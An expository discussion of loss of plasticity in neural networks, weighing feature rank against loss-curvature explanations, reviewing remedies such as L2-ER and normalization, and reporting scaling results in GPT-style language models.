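A quantity can be a cause of plasticity loss even if its correlation with plasticity changes sign, though Lyle and colleagues argue that it can't. For example, high rank might help, but the settings that produce it might also produce very large weights, which hurt more. Rank would then correlate with poor plasticity despite being useful. The experiment is strong evidence against rank as a general gauge of plasticity, but it doesn't rule out rank as one cause among several.

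"Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks" suggests that the curvature of the loss matters more than feature rank. When trained to fit random functions, networks from later in training learned more slowly but didn't get stuck at a higher error, as if the loss had become harder to descend. Layer normalization, which should make the loss smoother, was among the most effective remedies. It also improved double DQN across the Atari benchmark, though the researchers couldn't definitively attribute this to plasticity. But Dohare and colleagues found that normalization increased loss of plasticity in their tests, so the best remedy may depend on the task or the type of normalization.

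Feature rank is related to curvature, but only in part of the network. If the final layer predicts wᵀφ from features φ and the loss is the average squared error, the Hessian with respect to w is

H = (2/n) ΦᵀΦ.

The eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to w are twice the squared singular values of Φ/√n. When the features have low rank, the loss is therefore nearly flat along most directions of w, and gradient descent makes little progress there. But this Hessian doesn't measure curvature along the weights of earlier layers, which can still learn new features if their gradients are healthy.

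*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) found that networks lost directions of curvature as they lost plasticity across tasks based on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while earlier explanations failed in some settings. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) found that the Hessian's spectrum collapses at the start of a new task, before the network fails to learn it. This order supports the claim that the collapse causes the failure, though something else could still cause both.

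Prakash and colleagues also intervened on rank directly with L2-ER, a regularizer that combines a penalty on large weights with a term that keeps the effective rank of the features high. It prevented the Hessian from collapsing and maintained plasticity on a range of benchmarks. However, a weight penalty alone was enough on Continual ImageNet, so the combination's success doesn't show how much the rank term contributes. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* also cites evidence that the best remedies usually combine an L2 penalty with another intervention, which suggests that plasticity loss has several causes.

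One such cause may be the size of the targets. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a finding that targets far from zero cause particularly severe loss of plasticity. Such targets could also lower the measured rank without removing any feature, because the rank formulas here don't subtract the mean. In the example with 512 singular values, adding a shared mean whose singular value is ten times the sum of the others would reduce the threshold rank from 479 to 243.

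### Plasticity in larger models

Larger networks lose plasticity more slowly, but size doesn't seem to prevent the loss. Lyle and colleagues widened their convolutional network until it filled the memory of one GPU, and it still lost some plasticity on simple image tasks.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found the same in GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters. The models trained on text in a series of languages, and the researchers tested how well they could learn Vietnamese, which they had not seen. Larger models lost plasticity later, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. If the delay grew with the square root of model size, for example, a model 100 times larger would keep its plasticity only ten times longer.

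Plasticity also declined when the mixture of languages stayed fixed throughout training, so the decline doesn't require a sudden change of task. The largest of these models is small by current standards, and the trend may not hold for much larger ones. Worse performance on Vietnamese doesn't show whether effective rank is involved. Li and colleagues found that rank falls late in pretraining while accuracy on questions keeps improving, but a model can improve at its current task while becoming slower to learn a new one. Testing whether rank is linked to plasticity would require measuring both rank and the speed of learning a new language at the same checkpoints.
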